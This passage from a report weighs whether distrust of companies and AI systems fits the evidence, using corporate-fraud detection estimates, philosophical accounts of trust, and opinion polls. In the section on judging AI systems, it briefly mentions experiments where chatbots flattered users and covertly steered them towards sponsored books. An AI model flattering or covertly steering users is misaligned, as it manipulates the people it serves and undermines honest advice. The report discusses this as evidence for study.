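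A single experiment could test all three for both cases. Participants could read about a travel site that recommends a £580 flight when an equally good one costs £300. Researchers could vary whether the recommendation came from an employee or an AI system, whether the adviser was earning a commission for the site or had misread the prices, and whether the customer could easily check other fares. Participants would then say what they expected from the same adviser next time. If the commission damaged trust more than the mistake did, and by a similar amount for the employee and the AI system, step 5 would have much better support for AI than it has now.

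## Whether the distrust is warranted

People can have good reason for distrust and still distrust too much. Suppose one garage in ten invents repairs. Drivers have reason to be wary, because trusting every garage means sometimes paying for unnecessary work, but a driver who thinks all garages invent repairs is wrong about most of them. The experiments on motive show what makes people suspicious of companies, but to find out whether people are too suspicious or not suspicious enough, we have to compare their beliefs with how companies behave.

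### What makes distrust warranted

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it. People therefore need evidence about someone's honesty, competence, reliability and motives. Polls don't supply this evidence, because they record what other people think. O'Neill also distinguishes attitudes towards a whole type, such as bankers, from judgements about particular cases. Someone can reasonably have little trust in bank managers in general but a lot in their own.

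The political theorist Russell Hardin put more weight on motive. For him, one person trusts another when she believes he has a reason to take her interests seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, because the trusted person's interests then include hers. A customer who buys bread every morning can trust the baker in this sense, but a neighbour who only breathes the smoke from the oven can't, unless the law or his conscience gives the baker a reason to care about her.

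Hardin reasoned similarly about governments, as D'Cruz explains in *Trust and Distrust*. If officials have an incentive to arrange benefits for themselves, the people whose interests they might sacrifice are warranted in distrusting them. But an incentive is weaker evidence than a record of acting on it. In the example, every garage has an incentive to invent repairs, but only one in ten does so.

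D'Cruz also quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier's list of conditions that warrant distrust, which includes lying, breaking promises, manipulation, incompetence and a lack of concern for us. A corporation or an AI system can be incompetent or lack concern for us without any ill will.

These accounts suggest three tests of whether people's distrust fits the evidence:

- **Accuracy:** do people expect about as much misconduct as there is?
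- **Discrimination:** do they distrust the worse actors more than the better ones?
- **Responsiveness:** do they change their minds when they learn how an actor has behaved?

Distrust can pass one test and fail the others. Similarly, if it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is accurate on average, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

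### How many companies misreport their accounts

Barcellos and Emett asked 1,225 American adults in a national survey how common different kinds of misconduct were among public companies in 2023. On average, respondents thought that 47 per cent of companies had to restate unreliable accounts (publish corrected versions). Barcellos and Emett compare this with the actual rate, about 6 per cent a year, and treat gaps like this as evidence of cynicism.

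That comparison is fair for the question about companies that had to restate their accounts. But Barcellos and Emett also asked what share of companies should have restated but didn't, and the average answer was 48 per cent. Nobody can check that answer by counting restatements, because it concerns misreporting that was never made public.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to search the old accounts for problems, as did journalists and short sellers. The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million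 in assets. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred this misconduct.

Suppose that thirty companies in every thousand are misreporting. If close scrutiny exposes all thirty in one group, and ordinary scrutiny exposes ten in another, then ordinary scrutiny catches a third of them. In symbols, let $F$ stand for misconduct, $C$ for its discovery, $A$ for Andersen's former clients and $N$ for the other companies. Then

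$$P(C \mid F, N) = \frac{P(F \text{ and } C \mid N)}{P(F \text{ and } C \mid A)}$$

This holds if Andersen's clients had misbehaved as often as other companies and the extra scrutiny exposed all their misconduct. The ratio was 0.34 for restatements and 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed. Dyck and colleagues combined the two to get their best estimate of 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The ratio was higher for shareholder lawsuits (0.47) and for accounting cases brought by the SEC (0.52). They think these two ratios are too high, because a new auditor is unlikely to discover misconduct such as price-fixing.

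In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 13.5 per cent of large companies were misreporting in ways that they later corrected, leaving aside clerical errors. Dividing by the detection rate gives the share that were misreporting whether or not anyone noticed:

$$\frac{0.135}{0.33} \approx 0.41$$

The same calculation for securities fraud, which means misleading investors about something important, turns 3.4 per cent into 10 per cent.

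| What the figure counts | Share of companies in a year |
|---|---|
| Public's estimate: had to restate | 47% |
| Public's estimate: should have restated but did not | 48% |
| Announced a restatement | about 6% |
| Misreported and later corrected it, 1998–2005 | 13.5% |
| Misreported, whether caught or not, 1998–2005 | 41% (30% to 55%) |
| Committed alleged securities fraud, whether caught or not, 1998–2005 | 10% (7% to 14%) |

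The 13.5 per cent figure is higher than the 6 per cent figure partly because a restatement often covers several years. The 676 restatements in Dyck and colleagues' data covered 1,905 company-years, or nearly three years each.

The true figures are higher if the extra scrutiny missed some misconduct, and lower if Andersen's clients were worse than other companies to begin with. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them and looked better on some, but the tests could have missed a moderate difference. In those years, 16.4 per cent of Andersen's clients are known to have misreported, compared with 13.7 per cent of other companies. If that gap reflected worse behaviour, the detection rate would be about 0.40, and the share of companies misreporting would be 34 per cent instead of 41.

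Between 2004 and 2006, new cases appeared at about the same rate among Andersen's former clients as in the other group. If the extra scrutiny had only exposed problems a little earlier than they would otherwise have come to light, the former clients should have had fewer new cases in those years.

Whether the public is too cynical depends on how people understood the two questions. If they took both to be about roughly how often accounts are unreliable, their answers of 47 and 48 per cent are close to Dyck and colleagues' estimate of 41 per cent. If they took the questions literally, the two answers cover different companies, since a company that restated its accounts did not fail to restate them. Together the answers would then imply that about 95 per cent of companies had unreliable accounts, more than twice the estimate.

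People were also answering about 2023, while most of Dyck and colleagues' data predate the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened financial controls after Enron. Dyck and colleagues say they can't tell whether the law reduced misconduct. If 6 per cent of companies restate their accounts today and a third of misreporting still comes to light, about 18 per cent of companies misreport. Dyck and colleagues also list other researchers' estimates for earlier years, which cover different kinds of misconduct and vary widely. One estimate was that 10 to 15 per cent of newly listed companies committed financial fraud, while the model in another study implied that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their companies' accounts.

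People may have been guessing. Their average answers to the eight questions about misconduct fell between 42 and 64 per cent, whatever the offence. The lowest was for the share of companies that faced SEC action over insider trading. To reach 42 per cent of roughly 5,000 listed companies, the SEC would have to bring about 2,100 such cases a year. Between 2001 and 2014, it averaged 54 accounting enforcement releases a year. Those are a different kind of case, but they give an idea of how far off the public's answer was.

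Misreporting is also a poor measure of whether companies will exploit people regardless of law or ethics, as cynics believe. Dyck and colleagues warn against treating all of the 41 per cent as severe. Even their 10 per cent estimate for securities fraud consists of allegations that the companies settled out of court. By that estimate, nine in ten large companies were not committing securities fraud in a given year, though some may have been polluting rivers or overcharging customers.

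Barcellos and Emett's respondents were not especially cynical, averaging 3.18 on the survey's cynicism scale of 1 to 5. Their cynicism correlated only weakly (0.17) with their estimates of misconduct, and explained about 3 per cent of the variation in those estimates. Someone who thinks that half of companies publish bad accounts may blame incompetence.

### Telling one company from another

People are far more cynical about large companies than small ones, but the rates of misreporting discovered at each differ much less. During the two years that Dyck and colleagues studied most closely, old misreporting came to light at 6.1 per cent of large listed companies and 5.2 per cent of smaller listed ones, which are still much bigger than a family bakery. Securities fraud also seems to escape notice more often at the smaller companies. However, a single fraud at a large company can hurt more people,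 so large companies may deserve more distrust even if they are no more likely to cheat.

People who deal with a particular company do respond to evidence about it. Dyck and colleagues cite research which found that a company loses about 25 per cent of its market value when a fraud is revealed, almost entirely because investors, suppliers and customers think less of it and change the terms on which they deal with it. These responses are judgements in O'Neill's sense, and they are better informed than the attitudes that pollsters record. But they come too late for anyone who dealt with the company before the fraud was revealed, and Dyck and colleagues estimate that most frauds are never revealed.

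The general attitude changes too, but not always for good reasons. Barcellos and Emett's experiments showed that people are less cynical about companies whose executives say kind things. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. An honest executive and a dishonest one would therefore probably say the same thing, so a person who becomes less suspicious after hearing it has learned very little about the company.

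Better evidence is hard for most people to use. O'Neill notes that Britain and other countries spent decades strengthening audits, targets and inspections, yet polls showed trust falling during that time. She thinks one reason is that the resulting reports are too complicated for non-experts. Simplified versions such as school league tables are easier to read but can mislead, for example by treating a grade in one subject as equal to the same grade in any other. The people who report on companies are therefore partly responsible for the public's failure to tell good ones from bad.

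### AI systems, which have no base rate

Nobody has an estimate like Dyck and colleagues' for AI. The published rates of misbehaviour come from tests, not from ordinary use. A developer could apply the logic of the Andersen study by having outside investigators closely examine a random sample of ordinary sessions, then comparing their findings with what its routine monitoring had caught. Until somebody does that, we can't say whether the public expects too much harm from AI or too little.

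The opinions of people who know the technology well are a possible substitute. In 2025 Pew Research Center published a comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among the authors and speakers at AI conferences:

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
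| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

The experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public was, but they had almost as little confidence in the companies that make it. Ignorance of the technology might explain the public's pessimism about AI, but it can't easily explain the public's distrust of those companies. Many of the experts worked in the industry, and those in universities were less confident in the companies than those in private firms.

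The disagreement between AI experts and the public doesn't establish that the public is wrong about AI itself. An opinion piece in IPS Journal compares distrust of AI with distrust of genetically modified food, which 88 per cent of scientists in one survey but only 37 per cent of the American public considered safe. Those scientists were judging the safety of existing food, which others had studied at length, whereas the AI experts were forecasting the next twenty years, and only a small majority of them were optimistic. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make somebody an expert on how it will affect wages. Pew surveyed the AI experts and the public in 2024, so their answers can't reflect the incidents of 2026.

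Someone can also have good reason to distrust an AI system that works as intended. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical health insurer that uses AI to predict its customers' illnesses and set their premiums. Independent agencies have certified the system. A customer may still distrust it, because she can't see how it reached its answer and the insurer makes more money if it overestimates her risk. Paaßen and colleagues consider her distrust justified even if the insurer never overcharges anyone.

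That last claim goes too far if it means the insurer's record doesn't matter. The customer has a good reason to ask for evidence, but if ten years of audits showed the predictions were accurate, she should become less suspicious. Her distrust is also directed mainly at the insurer. D'Cruz discusses the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that we can only distrust someone to do what we believe they have committed to doing. Software makes no commitments of its own, so on this view people who say they distrust a chatbot must mostly be doubting the promises of the company behind it.

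People distinguish fairly well between uses of AI. Americans are less willing to let it decide insurance claims than to let it translate for patients, as Hardin's account would recommend, since an insurer gains by refusing a claim. People are worse at judging individual systems. Those in the experiments on flattery trusted the flattering chatbot more, and most people didn't notice when a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored books. People seem to judge companies better when they look at a particular case than when they answer a general question. The reverse may be true of AI, because a chatbot can gain its users' trust by talking to them.

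There is little sign yet that distrust of AI responds to how AI systems behave. Gallup recorded a sharp rise in distrust of technology companies in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. About as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in October as in February, although the attack became public in between. Different pollsters conducted the two polls, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. People who already expected the worst may also have seen no reason to change their minds.

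### The cost of too much distrust and too little

Even an accurate belief about misconduct doesn't settle what to do about it. Let $p$ be the chance that a company or an AI system fails someone, $G$ what she gains if it doesn't, and $L$ what she loses if it does. Relying on it is worthwhile, on average, if

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose an AI assistant would save a user £20 worth of time. If a mistake would cost her £1, she should use it unless the chance of a mistake is above 95 per cent. If the assistant can reach her bank account and a mistake would cost £2,000, she should not use it if the chance is above 1 per cent. If she puts the chance at 5 per cent, she should therefore use it in the first case but not in the second, even though her opinion of the assistant is the same in both.

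Investors face a similar choice. Barcellos and Emett note that shares have historically returned over four percentage points a year more than risk-free investments. Over thirty years, £10,000 grows to about £18,100 at 2 per cent a year and £57,400 at 6 per cent. They found that more cynical people in their survey were less willing to buy shares, even after adjusting for factors such as income, education and financial literacy. But this doesn't show that cynicism kept people out of the market, since losing money on shares may make people cynical. Cynicism also explained only an extra 0.2 per cent of the variation in how much people had saved and invested.

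Fraud is expensive too. Dyck and colleagues put the average loss at 25 per cent of a company's value if the fraud comes to light and about 11 per cent if it doesn't. Given that a third of frauds are detected and 10 per cent of companies commit them, the yearly loss to shareholders is

$$0.10 \times (0.33 \times 25\% + 0.67 \times 11\%) \approx 1.6\%$$

of the value of all US shares, or $830 billion in 2021. That leaves out losses to employees, customers and lenders.

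However, the historical return on shares already accounts for those losses. Someone who correctly believes that many companies cheat can still do well by owning small stakes in hundreds of them. Their distrust is a good reason not to put all their savings into one company or with one manager. O'Neill's example of misplaced trust is Bernard Madoff, whose clients included professionals who gave him billions.

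Too much distrust can do more harm when it leads people to reject something that protects them. O'Neill gives the example of some parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles. Their children could then infect others. According to the IPS Journal piece, public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima accident led Germany to close all its nuclear power stations, so it lost a low-carbon source of electricity.

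According to the same piece, many people who distrust vaccines believe that drug companies put profit before safety. Some drug companies have, including Purdue Pharma with OxyContin. But a company's misconduct is a poor reason to reject a product that independent researchers have tested on large numbers of people, because their results don't depend on the company's honesty. AI systems have had much less testing of this kind, and developers often control what outsiders can see and publish. Distrust of an AI developer is therefore a better reason to doubt its products than distrust of a drug company is to doubt a long-established vaccine.

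Too little distrust of software can also ruin people who never chose to use it. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes how the British Post Office installed accounting software that wrongly showed money missing from its branches. The Post Office believed the software over the people who ran the branches, and more than 700 prosecutions followed. The program wasn't AI, but an employer or a government department could make the same mistake with an AI system. The organisation then gains $G$ while somebody else suffers $L$, so it has less reason to be careful than a person deciding for herself.

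People who trust a dishonest company often find out when it cheats them, but people who avoid an honest one never see how it would have treated them. Knowles and colleagues describe a similar problem among officials who use software to look for benefit fraud. If the officials assume that many claimants are cheating, a long list of suspects looks like proof that the software works, even if most of the people on it are innocent. Mistaken distrust can therefore last a long time, especially when people can easily avoid what they distrust.

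Nobody can avoid mistakes by waiting for certainty. A lecture on the University of Cambridge website argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, so they will sometimes misplace it. Paaßen and colleagues accept that distrust may delay useful AI systems, but think the delay is worth it for many current uses because people need time to understand what they are agreeing to. Their argument is good for software that decides who gets welfare payments, but weaker for a tool that has already proved better than doctors at spotting a treatable cancer, because patients would die during the delay.

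### Distrust that starts from a stereotype

One objection is that distrust based on a stereotype can't be warranted, even if the stereotype is accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people hold a stereotype of profit-seeking companies and apply it to imaginary organisations they know almost nothing about. Films about robot uprisings may give people a similar stereotype of AI. If a person distrusts every chatbot because of a film she saw as a child, her distrust doesn't seem justified just because one of them later misbehaves.

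The usual reply is that the source of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A child who learns from a cartoon that sharks can bite is still right. In this report, warranted distrust has to fit the evidence about the other party's behaviour, and a belief can fit that evidence even if the person who holds it has never looked at any.

This reply works for accuracy but not for the other two tests. Distrust that comes entirely from a stereotype may happen to be correct, but a person who holds it will apply it equally to careful and careless developers, and will keep it if they all improve. The origin of distrust therefore helps predict how people will apply and revise it later. The evidence about companies is mildly encouraging here. People in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments became less suspicious after being reminded that customers can go elsewhere, so their suspicion was not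 completely fixed.

Distrust that looks like a stereotype may also be based on experience. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) treats warranted distrust as especially relevant to people whose groups have faced oppression. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of face recognition software that works less well for people with darker skin. Someone who has seen such systems fail her friends has evidence that the next one may fail too, even if she can't explain how it works and the people it serves well have noticed no problem. She should still give up her distrust if tests show that the next system works equally well for everyone.

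Stereotypes are objectionable partly because they harm the people they describe. D'Cruz notes that distrusting a person means thinking badly of her, and that someone who does so wrongly may owe her an apology. This is a strong reason to be careful about distrusting an employee or a welfare claimant because of a generalisation, but a much weaker one in the case of an oil company. Distrust may reduce the company's sales and hurt its employees' feelings, but the company itself has no feelings to hurt.
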